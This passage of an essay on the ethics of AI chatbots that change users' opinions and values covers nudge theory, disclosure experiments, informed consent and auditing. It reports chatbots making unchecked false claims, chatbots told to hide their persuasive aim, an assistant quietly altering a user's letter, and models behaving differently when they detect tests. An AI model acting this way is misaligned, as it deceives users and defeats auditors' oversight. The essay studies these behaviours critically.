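The third condition rules out the most. According to Saghai, time pressure, stress, tiredness, distraction, mental overload and deference to authority can all weaken people's resistance. So can deception, because people are less guarded with a source they expect to be truthful. He gives the example of a televised medicine advert that shows butterflies and happy people while a monotonous voice reads out the side effects. Viewers can resist it, but not easily, so Saghai calls it a "prod" instead of a nudge. In his view, rational persuasion doesn't control people at all, because they can judge the reasons for themselves.

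The most persuasive chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues tested made more claims than most users could check during the conversation, and many of those claims were false. By Saghai's test, such a chatbot is probably closer to a prod than to a rational persuader, even though it offers reasons.

The test suits choices better than values, because it depends on whether someone could refuse if they wanted to. Saghai accepts that it doesn't apply when an influence creates a preference where there was none. If Martin had never thought about rent control, he would have had no wish to resist. In a reply to commentators, Saghai (2013) describes the abilities needed to resist as recognising and resolving a conflict between goals. A chatbot that gradually changed Martin's goals would remove the conflict that might have alerted him. The changed-judge objection therefore applies to refusing influence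 as well as to reversing it. A fair test would be whether Martin could easily have acted on the wishes he had before the conversations began.

### What openness requires

Thaler and Sunstein also adopted the philosopher John Rawls's publicity principle, under which a government shouldn't choose a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its citizens. Officials could satisfy this principle without telling anyone about a policy, as long as they would be able and willing to defend it publicly.

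The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued that governments should actually inform people of efforts to shape their choices, even if this makes the efforts less effective (reported in De Marco and Douglas, 2023, *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*). Their underlying objection is to controlling another person's choice. Collins, in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes their claim that calculated shaping "still imposes the will of one agent on another", even if the person would have chosen just as poorly without it. They grant that a speaker who tries to persuade rationally may succeed because of a soft smile or an air of authority, but they still see a huge difference in aim between offering someone reasons and shaping their choice.

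Information about an influence can describe the technique in general or identify each use of it. Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, imagines a government that fights obesity by splicing pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme, too briefly for viewers to notice. If the government announces that it uses such images, people know about the technique but can't tell when a particular image is affecting them. In the cafeteria, people can tell when the technique is being used because they can see where the fruit is.

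Bovens thinks it is enough that a watchful person could identify each nudge and the intention behind it, then raise the alarm if the government went too far. This condition protects people who never agreed to nudging. Without it, a government with permission to use subliminal images could secretly add advertisements for itself before an election. He doesn't think the cafeteria needs a billboard explaining its layout, partly because nudges tend to work best when people don't notice them.

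People differ in how watchful they are. In *Nudging, Transparency, and Watchfulness*, Ivanković and Engelen (2019) consider several standards for who must be able to spot a nudge. If an untrained person paying ordinary attention must be able to spot every nudge, many useful nudges fail the standard. Teaching everyone to spot every technique would be exhausting and might not work, since LeBoeuf and Shafir found that even careful thinkers are susceptible to framing. Relying on expert whistleblowers would make everyone else depend on a few people, who might issue more warnings than anyone could use.

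Ivanković and Engelen's own proposal is less demanding for ordinary people, who would learn the basics of how nudges work and could look up the details when something seemed to be steering them the wrong way. Governments would list their nudges and the purpose of each in a public register, similar to an online database of laws.

### From a shelf to a conversation partner

Bovens's watchful person would have more trouble with a chatbot than with a cafeteria. One customer can photograph a shelf and warn the rest because they all see the same shelf, whereas a chatbot gives each user different answers, usually in private. Martin can read every sentence it sends him, but he can't see which arguments it left out or whether it gave his neighbour the opposite advice. Someone would have to compare many conversations to find the pattern. A persuasive chatbot may be closer here to the subliminal carrots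 than to the fruit at eye level.

One of the experiments on moral judgment supports this worry. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, participants rated the persuasive chatbot as no more convincing than one that discussed neutral subjects. Teng and colleagues infer that the participants weren't aware of the influence. The evidence is indirect, because a person can notice an attempt at persuasion and still rate it unconvincing.

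A chatbot can also respond to refusal, unlike a shelf that has fruit in front of the cake. If Martin rejects an argument, the chatbot can answer his objection, try a different argument and return to the subject the next day. He has to keep refusing, including when he is tired or distracted.

It is also less clear what refusing means. Martin could leave the conversation, ask the chatbot to stop arguing about rents, or listen to the arguments and keep his opinion. Leaving takes one click, but he loses a lot if the same chatbot drafts his letters and manages his calendar. Asking it to stop is more like taking the cake, because he gives up nothing else. A company could provide a setting that stops persuasion on a chosen topic without changing the rest of the service. No setting can guarantee that Martin will be able to listen and keep his opinion, because that depends on how well he can judge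 the arguments.

Conversation helps with openness because Martin can ask a chatbot what it is trying to do. Disclosure can also adapt to the user. Calboli's *Personalized transparency in digital nudging* considers how digital systems could personalise safeguards as well as nudges. For example, a chatbot could repeat its notice when Martin was about to sign a petition. But a company that tailored notices to each user could also learn which wording people ignore.

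### Four kinds of disclosure

"This chatbot is transparent" could mean that the company has disclosed any of four things:

| What the company discloses | What Martin might read |
|---|---|
| Identity | You are talking to an AI system. |
| Attempt | It is trying to change your opinion. |
| Direction | It is arguing for rent control. |
| Interest | A property company is paying for it. |

The sponsor's identity can matter even to someone who knows the other three. Martin might assume that a tenants' group sponsored a chatbot that argued for rent control. If he learned that the sponsor was a property company whose new flats would be exempt, he might look harder at what the chatbot had told him about exemptions.

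All but the first concern someone's purpose, so they don't cover influence that nobody intended. If training on users' ratings has made a chatbot flatter people, the company can truthfully say that it isn't trying to change anyone's views. De Marco and Douglas separate facts about how someone has arranged a choice, facts about the effect this tends to have, and facts about who arranged it and why. If tests showed that a month of use made people more certain of whatever they already believed, a company with no purpose to disclose could still tell users about that effect.

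### Disclosed defaults and warnings about bias

Some experiments on disclosure concern defaults, the options that apply unless a person chooses otherwise. Ivanković and Engelen describe a 2015 study by George Loewenstein and colleagues on the instructions people leave about their future medical care. Telling people that a default was steering their decision didn't significantly weaken its effect. Sunstein suggests that people may not have focused on the information or may not have cared about it.

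Coglode's *Transparency Effect*, a summary of research by Bruns and colleagues (2018), likewise reports that disclosing a nudge didn't reduce its effect. Coglode concludes that openness and effectiveness needn't conflict. This seems too general, because Ivanković and Engelen cite another study in which some people who opposed government nudges reacted against them.

Defaults are also a poor guide to persuasion. Someone who knows about a default may still accept it to save effort, or because they assume whoever set it had a good reason. Martin saves no effort by adopting a chatbot's opinion on rent control.

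Evidence on biased writing assistants is closer to the case of chatbots. Williams-Ceci and colleagues studied AI writing tools that favour one side of an issue. According to Teng and colleagues, the tools shifted users' attitudes even when users were explicitly warned about the bias. One possible reason is that people who accept a suggested sentence end up making the argument themselves, and a warning about the tool may not make them doubt their own text.

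### Labels that say "AI"

Telling people they are dealing with AI seems to make little difference to how much they change their minds. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, cite two earlier results. Gallegos and colleagues found that labelling written messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. Boissin and colleagues found that conversations were similarly persuasive whether people believed their partner was an AI system or a human.

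Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, compared bots with people. They asked 200 participants, in Hebrew, five yes-or-no policy questions, such as whether to tax foods high in saturated fat. Participants then either chatted with a partner on the messaging app Telegram or read paragraphs the partner had written, and answered the questions again. Participants knew beforehand whether the partner was a human or a bot.

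| | Answers changed, bot partner | Answers changed, human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Chatted with the partner | 19.2% | 23.6% |
| Read the partner's paragraphs | 18.4% | 21.2% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, though with 50 people in each group the experiment could have missed modest ones. The experiment also had no control group that simply answered twice, so some of the changes may have been ordinary inconsistency. Because everyone knew what kind of partner they had, the experiment can't show what would have happened without disclosure. It does suggest that knowing a partner is a bot doesn't stop people from changing their minds.

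### Disclosing the intent to persuade

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested an identity label and a notice of persuasive intent in the same experiment. They ran it with 1,500 UK adults in July 2026, the week before an EU rule requiring chatbot providers to tell users they are dealing with AI took effect. Each participant rated a policy on a hundred-point scale, talked with a chatbot for two to six rounds, and rated the policy again. The chatbot argued for the policy using facts and evidence, and had instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. The experiment used 60 policies on which earlier chatbots had been relatively persuasive.

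One group saw no notice. A second saw a card before the conversation and a banner during it, both stating that the chatbot was an AI. The third group's card also said that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion and not to reveal this aim. It named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted the instructions and described the method. People had to stay on the card for at least ten seconds.

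| Group | People | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 509 | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 494 | 13.1 points |
| AI label and notice of intent | 497 | 6.3 points |

The AI label had practically no effect, and the results rule out a change of more than 3.7 points in either direction. People probably already knew they were talking with an AI. In every group, at least 98% said afterwards that they had talked with an AI chatbot, and almost 30% of people who had seen no label remembered seeing one.

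The notice of intent halved the shift, and its estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies. People who saw it looked harder for flaws in the arguments and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They didn't leave early, and after the two compulsory rounds they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice.

Two older theories predict that a warning will strengthen resistance. The psychologist Jack Brehm argued in 1966 that people push back when they feel someone is threatening their freedom. In 1994, Marian Friestad and Peter Wright argued that people who recognise a persuasion attempt use what they know about such attempts to deal with it. The experiment fits the second theory better, because the notice made people much more aware that someone had tried to persuade them but not significantly angrier. This evidence isn't conclusive, since the researchers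 measured these reactions after the change in opinion.

The experiment can't separate the effects of the notice's parts. Much of the effect may have come from telling people that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its aim, because that is a good reason for distrust that an honest campaign wouldn't give. The experiment also didn't test what happens when people learn whose interest the chatbot serves. The researchers told every group that the conversation came from "a campaign promoting this policy", without naming the campaign. That hinted at which side the chatbot would take, yet people who didn't get the notice of intent still moved by about 13 points.

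A real chatbot might also counteract the notice. In the experiment, the system running the chatbot had no data on which notice each person had seen, so the chatbot couldn't adapt its replies to it. A company's chatbot could mention the notice itself and use this apparent honesty to win trust. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that the notice may have less effect once people are used to it. On the other hand, the experiment required at least two rounds of conversation, and in ordinary life a warning might lead some people not to start. Some participants may also have understated how much their views had changed because they didn't want to seem easily led.

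### If people know and still change their minds

People moved by 6.3 points even with this explicit notice, and disclosing a default seems to weaken its effect very little. It is therefore unclear whether openness protects anyone.

Ivanković and Engelen argue that when a nudge still works after disclosure, whether this is a problem depends on why it works. People may approve of its aim, or they may be unable to resist it easily even when they know about it. Only the second is a problem, but the average effect is the same in both cases. If disclosure weakens the nudge, people have probably realised that it conflicts with their goals, and the loss of effectiveness is welcome.

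Averages can also hide successful protection. Suppose a fifth of a chatbot's users would object to persuasion about housing and the rest would not. Without a notice, everyone's views shift by 10 points. With one, the objectors' views don't shift and the others' still shift by 10. The average shift falls only from 10 to 8, although the notice has protected everyone who wanted protection. The same fall could occur if the objectors' views still shifted by 10 points and the others became too suspicious of good arguments, so that their views shifted by only 7.5.

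To tell these cases apart, experimenters would have to ask people beforehand whether they minded being persuaded on the topic. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that the effect of their notice depended on people's initial support for the policy. But initial support doesn't show whether people mind being persuaded, because someone can oppose rent control and still be glad to hear the case for it.

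De Marco and Douglas doubt that people need to know about an influence to resist it. They imagine Jacob, who has avoided unhealthy food for years. His company puts expensive, unhealthy snacks at eye level to sell more of them. Without suspecting anything, Jacob looks for the healthier option and takes it. Because a critic might say that the snacks never tempted Jacob, so he had nothing to resist, they add Liliana, who doesn't know about the company's plan either. She is tempted, but she reminds herself why she is on a diet and walks past. They conclude that the link between openness and ease of resistance is weak at best.

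But Jacob and Liliana both have a settled goal. A landlord with firm views on rent control could similarly resist a chatbot without knowing its purpose. A user who hasn't formed a view has no such goal, and disclosure can give them a reason to be careful. They may have no opinion about rents but a strong one about property companies that pose as neutral advisers. If so, disclosing the sponsor's interest may help undecided people most.

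Disclosure protects people only roughly, because it gives them a reason to be suspicious without identifying which claims are wrong. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results don't show whether people rejected the weakest arguments or discounted all of them. A health service that used a chatbot to correct a vaccine rumour might also be less persuasive if it announced its aim.

### Openness as respect and accountability

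Another answer is that people are entitled to know about an attempt to influence them, even if knowing changes nothing. If a friend who recommends a car earns a commission on the sale, the buyer has a right to know, even if they would buy it anyway. Hausman and Welch's demand fits this view because it doesn't depend on disclosure weakening a nudge. Sunstein (2015) offers a related reason in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, where he describes manipulation as influence that doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective choice and considers it an affront to their dignity.

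Openness also lets other people hold the influencer to account. Schmidt's *The Power to Nudge* (2017) discusses the objection that nudges are less conspicuous than taxes and mandates, so they give governments power that citizens can't easily control. The objection is at least as strong against a company, because users can't vote its managers out. If a sponsor has to disclose its aim, journalists, rivals and regulators can respond even if Martin doesn't.

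The experiment on persuasive intent partly supports this view. People who saw the notice of intent judged the campaign's methods less acceptable than people who saw only the AI label, and they favoured stronger penalties. Both effects were small, about a third of a point on seven-point scales, but they show that a group can move towards a policy while thinking worse of the campaign behind it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr treat this as a drawback for anyone who uses AI to persuade, including governments with good aims. It could also give sponsors a motive to hide their aims, unless they expect to get caught.

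Respect requires more than a notice, though. Ivanković and Engelen discuss critics who hold that manipulation can be wrong even when it is open. If a chatbot warns Martin that it is trying to change his mind and then lies to him, it has still deceived him. A company could also use disclosure as an excuse, much as it could use a reset button. The AI label would be especially convenient for this because it barely reduces the company's persuasive power.

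### What the two answers ask of designers

If openness is meant to protect people, designers should judge a notice by its results. It should appear just before the conversation, because a line in the terms of service comes too early for some users and goes unread by most. The company should test whether people who don't want to be persuaded stop changing their minds. If they don't, a clearer notice may not be enough, and the chatbot may have to stop arguing or stay within a limit on how far it shifts people's views. Refusal must also be easy, which means that Martin can turn off the persuasion and keep the assistant.

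If the purpose is respect and accountability, the notice has to be true and complete whether or not anyone changes their behaviour. Outsiders need enough information to check it, such as the chatbot's instructions and a sample of its conversations. A register like the one Ivanković and Engelen propose for governments could list which chatbots have instructions to promote a view, and on whose behalf. A register entry wouldn't help Martin while he was reading an argument. A vivid warning on his screen might, but it wouldn't tell a journalist whether the chatbot was giving other users the same arguments. A company that accepts both purposes therefore needs both kinds of disclosure.

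Neither purpose requires a warning on every message, which people would soon stop reading. A chatbot could state its sponsor's aim at the start, repeat it when it began to argue for the sponsor's position, and answer truthfully whenever a user asked about it. Requiring truthful answers would rule out the instruction to conceal its goal that the chatbot received in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. The same requirement would apply to a general-purpose assistant with hidden instructions on one subject, whose users would otherwise have no reason to expect it to try to persuade them.

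## Consent to having one's values changed

People who know that a chatbot is trying to change their opinions haven't necessarily consented to it. A patient may know what a surgeon plans and still refuse. Medicine has the most developed rules on when consent is valid, and those rules may also suit AI tutors, therapists and moral advisers that could change what people value.

### What informed consent requires

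Consent can make it acceptable to do something that would otherwise wrong a person, such as operating on them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a patient's consent is valid only if they have the capacity to decide, receive the relevant information, understand it and agree voluntarily. Patients can later withdraw consent, and participants in medical research can leave a study at any time.

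From the 1970s, philosophers came to justify these rules mainly as protecting autonomy rather than health. In an influential 1986 book, Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp described informed consent as autonomous authorisation and distinguished it from consent that merely satisfies an institution's rules. Someone who accepts a chatbot's terms of service without reading them may have satisfied the provider's rules without authorising anything.

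Most American courts that considered how much doctors must tell patients used to require only what doctors customarily disclosed. In 1972 a federal appeals court rejected that standard in *Canterbury v Spence*, the case of a 19-year-old whose surgeon hadn't warned him of a roughly 1% risk of paralysis from a back operation. The judges doubted that doctors had a shared custom, and objected that relying on one would let doctors decide what patients could know. They required doctors to disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant, along with the alternatives and the likely result of no treatment.

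The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar rule in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), and extended it to risks that the doctor knows, or should know, would matter to the particular patient. An obstetrician hadn't told Mrs Montgomery, who was anxious about a vaginal birth, of a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck. The risk of a nerve injury to the baby's arm was only about 1 in 500, but the judges held that percentages alone can't show whether a risk is significant. They also required doctors to discuss the options in terms the patient can understand, and a signed form doesn't prove that a doctor has done this.

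Both courts let doctors withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient, but not on the grounds that the patient might then refuse the treatment. Mrs Montgomery's obstetrician had a policy of not mentioning the shoulder risk because women would then ask for caesareans. A company would be making the same excuse if it hid that its chatbot was meant to persuade because disclosure would make it less persuasive.

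### What an AI company would have to ask

Most AI answers don't need a consent procedure, just as patients don't sign a form for a routine blood test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consent suggests stricter requirements when an intervention is risky, touches on disputed values, or comes from an unsupervised practitioner with a conflict of interest. An AI tutor that corrects fractions would need almost no consent, but an AI moral adviser that might change how much someone thinks they owe their parents would need much more, especially if a sponsor had chosen its views.

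We can consistently require chatbots to get a person's consent before trying to change their values, even if we let governments run anti-smoking campaigns without asking each smoker. A chatbot is more like a doctor than a public campaign, because it talks to one person in private and often has their trust. Most people would condemn a doctor who mocked a patient's smell to make them quit smoking.

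What a company should disclose depends on the product. The maker of an ethics tutor should say whether the tutor is meant to improve students' reasoning or to lead them to particular conclusions. The maker of a therapy chatbot should tell users that they could become dependent on it. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) reports good evidence that mental health chatbots relieve acute distress, but less clear evidence about their effect on long-term well-being. Some users of Replika, a companion app, became so dependent that they couldn't go for a walk without it.

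Companies often won't know how months of using their AI affect people's values. In medicine, consent can be valid even when research is too early for anyone to know the side effects. But a company shouldn't be able to avoid disclosing effects by never looking for them, so a consent rule would also have to require testing.

People can misunderstand what they are agreeing to. Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, points out that someone who consents to a treatment under one description may not consent to it under another. A student might accept "personalised ethics lessons" from an AI tutor but refuse lessons that tend to make students care less about their family's religion. The company providing the tutor could check understanding by asking students to explain the likely effects in their own words. It shouldn't let the tutor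 argue for consent, because a system that can change someone's values can probably also talk them into consenting.

Refusal also has to be a real option. A patient's consent is doubtful if they fear that refusing will worsen their care, even when nobody has threatened this. A student whose school uses the tutor to set grades may have a similar fear. A free therapy chatbot doesn't coerce someone who can't afford a human therapist, but that person could choose more freely if the company also offered help that didn't aim to change their values.

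The capacity a person needs to consent depends on the decision. Someone with severe depression may be able to choose a maths tutor but not to judge a course of therapy that could change how they see their marriage.

A valid request for consent would therefore cover:

- which beliefs or values the system may change, and in which direction
- the methods it uses
- how much earlier users changed, how long the changes lasted, and what nobody has tested
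- who chose the aim and who benefits from it
- the alternatives, including the same service without the influence
- how to stop, and which effects may remain afterwards

Suppose Helen is considering using an AI moral adviser. The company might tell her that its test users' willingness to give money to strangers rose by 8 points on a 100-point scale over three months, and that half of this change remained after a year. It should also tell her that some users gave less to their families, and that switching the adviser off may not restore her earlier views.

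### Choosing without knowing what it will be like

Even with all this information, Helen may not know what it would be like to have different values. Paul, whose idea of transformative experience came up earlier, thinks the usual way of deciding doesn't work for such choices. In *Transformative Choice*, Paul (2015) argues that someone who doesn't know what being a parent is like can't rationally decide to become one based on what they think it would be like for them.

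Villiger (2024) sets out the reasoning in *Transformative Experience*. To choose rationally, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, adds up the results, and takes the option with the highest total. Part of an outcome's value is what it would be like to live it, and Paul holds that people have to imagine this for themselves. If they have never experienced anything of the kind, they can't imagine it, so they can't assign the outcome a value.

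Suppose Helen scores her present life at 50. The adviser has a 0.6 probability of leaving her values as they are and a 0.4 probability of transforming them, giving her a life with a score of *v*. The expected value of using the adviser is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4*v*, or 30 + 0.4*v*. This exceeds 50 only if *v* is above 50, and Helen doesn't know *v*.

She has a further problem if the adviser would change how she scores lives. The new life might score 20 by her present values and 90 by her new ones, so the expected value would be 38 or 66. Even a perfect preview of that life wouldn't settle which score to use. The dispute between earlier and later selves arises here before anything has happened.

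Philosophers have offered several replies to Paul:

- **People can imagine more than Paul allows.** Someone who helped raise a much younger sibling already knows something about parenthood. Paul answers that, for such a person, becoming a parent may no longer be transformative. But Villiger also cites a meta-analysis which found that people predict their feelings about transformative events no worse than their feelings about familiar ones.
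- **They can ask others.** The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience they can't describe. It seems rational to look. Paul objects that relying on other people's verdicts makes a major life choice less one's own.
- **They can choose for other reasons.** Krister Bykvist and Orri Stefánsson, in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (2017), dispute how much weight Paul gives to what an experience is like. Helen might want to become more generous because she thinks it is right, however it feels.
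- **They can rely on their present preferences.** On the standard theory of rational choice, a transformative decision is just a very uncertain one. This makes the decision possible by letting the earlier self make it.

Paul's own solution is to choose a new experience in order to discover what it is like. This has found little support, partly because it doesn't help someone choose between two transformative options.

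The replies make it plausible that Helen can choose sensibly with partial knowledge, as people do when they marry or emigrate. They are less convincing about the change in her values, because the changed-judge objection also applies to testimony from the adviser's satisfied users. Jacobs makes this point with Paul's example of becoming a vampire, saying it isn't very reassuring that no vampires regret the change.

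### Psychedelic therapy

Psychedelic-assisted therapy is probably the closest medical case. It combines psychotherapy with a drug such as psilocybin, and may change a patient's outlook as well as relieve their depression.

The evidence that psychedelics change people's metaphysical beliefs is mixed. Timmermann and colleagues report in *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* that users moved away from the view that everything is physical, and that most of the shifts in belief lasted up to six months. But the commentary *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research* cites a later study that followed people over time and found little or no change in such beliefs.

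Results on personality also differ. The review *Sustained effects of single doses of classical psychedelics in humans* describes a study of 52 people who were still more open to new experiences 14 months after taking psilocybin, and another of 16 people that found no personality change after a year. In *Effects of psilocybin therapy on personality structure*, patients with depression had become more open and less neurotic three months after treatment. They had started out more open than average, perhaps because less open people don't volunteer for such trials. Doctors can therefore tell patients that a lasting personality change is possible, but not how likely it is.

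The bioethicists William Smith and Dominic Sisti propose telling patients about these possibilities explicitly. In their sample wording, patients learn that they may experience "a greater sense of extroversion", a loss of self, or a feeling that everything is connected. Smith and Sisti also want doctors to discuss therapeutic touch and the rare risks to mental health. They admit that nobody can fully convey the experience in advance, but point out that we accept people's consent to marriage and ordinary psychotherapy even though people can't fully imagine the effects of those either.

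Jacobs thinks fuller disclosure solves only part of the problem. Consent gives a doctor permission, and it also helps patients choose what suits their values. Fuller disclosure could make the permission valid, but patients still couldn't judge whether the treatment suited them, because they would learn the relevant facts only by having it.

Villiger (2024), in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, disagrees, arguing that patients can choose by their own values without knowing what the experience will be like. It can be enough to know that their present condition is bad, that they want to change it, and that the treatment offers an effective way to do so. The argument should also apply to a depressed person considering a therapy chatbot. It hardly applies to Martin, who wasn't suffering from his opinion on rent control and had no general wish to be rid of it.

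Villiger accepts one important difference between psychedelics and ordinary psychotherapy. Psychotherapy usually changes people over months or years, so they can reconsider after each session. A single psychedelic session can change someone's outlook before they have a chance to object, and may leave them more suggestible for some time. A moral adviser that worked slowly would be more like psychotherapy, while Armstrong's ten-minute conversation would be more like a psychedelic session.

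### What withdrawing consent can do

Consent lifts a prohibition on certain acts, and withdrawing it restores the prohibition. If Helen withdraws her consent, the company has to stop trying to change her values. Her withdrawal doesn't make the earlier conversations wrong, provided her consent to them was valid, and it doesn't undo their effects. Similarly, a patient can refuse a second operation but can't refuse one she has already had.

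Withdrawal is therefore most useful early. If the adviser moves Helen by 1 point a week for 40 weeks and none of the change fades, withdrawing after 10 weeks prevents 30 points of change, while withdrawing after 38 weeks prevents only 2. She may also no longer want to withdraw by then.

If the company had concealed a sponsor, her original consent would have been invalid. Besides stopping, the company should tell her what it hid and, if she agrees, correct any false claims.

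Some people would rather not hear all this. Under *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, patients may decline to discuss the risks, so Helen could presumably decline to hear the details. But the encyclopedia entry on consent suggests that people may be unable to waive their right to leave a clinical trial, just as they can't sell themselves into slavery. By analogy, Helen could ask the adviser to be strict with her, but the company shouldn't hold her to a promise to keep using it.

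### Asking once or asking again

A company could ask for consent once, at the start. The advantage is that the system hasn't yet influenced the person. But the person also knows least about the system then, and the consent may have to cover changes that nobody foresaw. Since 2018, US rules have let people who give blood for one study authorise its use in future studies without approving each one. Bioethicists are usually more reluctant to let patients authorise whatever treatment a doctor thinks best. Blanket consent to any change in one's values seems closer to the patient's case than to the blood sample.

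Renewed consent lets people use what they have learned. Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd argue in *Expanding Transformative Experience* (2019) that many transformations build up gradually. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit recommended easing into big decisions, as when a couple live together before marrying, because doing so reduces the disruption and leaves a way out. Perhaps Helen could rationally take many small steps towards new values even if she couldn't rationally take them all at once.

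This has the same drawback as Martin's eight small permissions, and an outer limit would help here too. Helen could set it when she first consents, before the adviser has influenced her. When asked again later, she could stop or slow down, but she could not raise the limit on her own.

The company could ask for her consent when something important changes, such as the sponsor, the subject or the model version, or when her views have moved a long way, rather than every month. Buijsman and colleagues similarly recommend adding some friction to choices so that people keep values that are authentically their own.

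### An assistant that asks permission

In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) tested what happens when an assistant asks before giving its view. In an online experiment, 360 US adults imagined managing a $10,000 investment in a start-up. They worked with an AI assistant on a letter recommending the company to other investors, then sent it. Sixteen days later in the story, a leading investor withdrew $6,000. All participants then chose to withdraw completely, signed a statement explaining why, and told the assistant to write a letter cancelling the investment.

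The assistant followed a different script in each of six groups. In one, it wrote the letter without objecting. In another, it asked whether the participant wanted to hear its view, based on their earlier work together, or go straight to the letter. Of the 61 people it asked, 37 chose to listen. Yang then counted how many people in each group had switched from cancelling the investment back to keeping it open until the funding became clearer.

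| Group | People | Went back to keeping the investment open |
|---|---|---|
| Asked, and chose to listen | 37 | 67.6% |
| Asked, and declined | 24 | 41.7% |
| Everyone the assistant asked | 61 | 57.4% |
| Assistant wrote the letter without objecting | 60 | 43.3% |

People chose whether to listen to the advice, so the 26-point gap between listeners and decliners doesn't measure its effect. Those who already had doubts about cancelling were probably both more curious about the assistant's view and more likely to change course even without hearing it.

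Yang did randomly assign people to be asked or not, so comparing the last two rows is fairer. They differ by 14 points, but with groups this small the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −4 to 32. If asking affected only the people who went on to listen, the advice moved them by about 23 points on average, though this estimate is even less certain. But the question itself may have unsettled people by hinting that the assistant disagreed.

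Only 60.7% of the people the assistant asked ended up sending a letter, compared with 88.3% when it wrote the letter without objecting. Yang concludes that assistants should save such questions for decisions with high enough stakes.

Influence without permission was harder to notice. In another group, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the change, and 45 of 60 people sent it. They rated this assistant as trying no harder to change their minds than the one that had done as they asked. When the assistant asked permission, people recognised an attempt at persuasion.

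The experiment measured a change of plan in a made-up scenario. It didn't test whether people would consent to a change in their values, or whether those who agreed to hear a view understood how much it might affect them.

### People whom consent doesn't cover

Young children can't give informed consent to having their values changed, so adults must decide for them. Adult patients who lose capacity may have left instructions or have known values that a relative can follow. A child's values are still forming, so parents have much less evidence of what the child would want, and they may have their own aims. A father could ask an AI tutor to keep his daughter loyal to the family's politics. His permission wouldn't show that this was acceptable to her, now or later. A better guide is whether she will grow up able to question what the tutor taught her.

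People in a crisis may be unable to consent, and there may be no time to ask. In *Canterbury v Spence*, the judges accepted that doctors can treat someone who can't consent if the harm from waiting is imminent and greater than the harm from treatment. By the same reasoning, a chatbot could try to talk a suicidal user out of killing himself that night, but it couldn't use the emergency to change his religion or his views on marriage. Once he has recovered, the company should tell him what the chatbot tried to do and ask before continuing.

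Consent also covers only what happens to the person who gives it. If Helen's adviser persuades her to give away a third of her income, her husband and children will bear some of the cost without having agreed to anything. We don't usually let a husband veto the books his wife reads, and it would be strange to let him veto her moral adviser. But if ten million people consent to the same adviser, everyone else will be affected by how those people vote and treat their neighbours. Governments set speed limits through public decisions, without asking every driver to consent. How far one company may change a whole population's values seems to call for a public decision too, even if every user has consented.

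## Measuring influence and enforcing limits

A government that capped how far one company could change people's values would have to check whether the company complied. Nobody can observe beliefs or values directly, and Kanwal and Tran's framework treats them as hidden quantities that a system can only estimate from what people do, write and choose. Auditors would have to make the same kind of estimate, and each way of doing it has weaknesses.

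### Four ways to measure a shift

The simplest method is to survey people before and after they use a system. Wu and colleagues had participants mark their view on a slider from 0% to 100%, read an AI-written answer, and mark their view again. The slider couldn't rest at 50%, so even participants without an opinion had to pick a side. A surprisingly large number moved away from the AI's position, often after misreading which side it was on. An auditor who looked only at the average would have mistaken these misreadings for resistance.

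Asking about values can also change them. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often form their preferences on the spot, and express different ones depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. Martin may never have weighed tenants' security against owners' rights until a survey asked him to. Researchers can check for this by giving the first survey to only half of the people in each group. If the chatbot affects people who took that survey differently from those who didn't, the survey is part of the cause.

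Auditors can't separate the chatbot's influence from that of the news with surveys alone, so they also need a randomly chosen comparison group. Kanwal and Tran cite two such experiments on Facebook. In one, with 689,003 users, changing what appeared in users' feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. In the other, people who lost access to Facebook before the 2018 US election followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. Large companies can run such experiments, but measuring influence this way means exposing people to it, and many criticised the first experiment because Facebook hadn't asked those users for permission.

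Auditors could instead infer people's views from their conversations with the chatbot. This interrupts nobody and can cover millions of users. The study of Claude, for example, used 1.5 million conversations. But people's messages don't always reveal what they believe. A student who asks for the best case for rent control may just have an essay due, and Martin may stop mentioning housing because he has made up his mind. Auditors also can't tell from the conversations what either of them would have thought without the chatbot.

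Simulated users avoid that last problem, because before releasing a chatbot, a developer can run the same simulated Martin with and without it thousands of times. But a language model playing Martin may not change its answers when the real Martin would change his mind. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so the chatbot might also argue less forcefully with a simulated user than with a real one.

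Of the four methods, only the randomised comparison measures influence on real people. Simulations and conversation data are still useful for deciding which systems and topics to test that way.

### How many people an audit needs

Suppose a regulator wants to detect an average shift of 1 point on a 100-point scale. Opinions already differ a lot between people, so two randomly chosen groups will rarely have exactly the same average. If the standard deviation is 25 points, the number of people needed in each group is:

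*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (25/1)² = 9,800

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, so the audit would falsely flag a chatbot with no effect one time in twenty. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the audit would detect a true 1-point shift four times out of five.

The number falls if everyone also takes a survey beforehand, because their first answers predict much of the variation in their later ones. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.8 between the two:

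| True average shift | People per group, one survey | People per group, with a survey beforehand |
|---|---|---|
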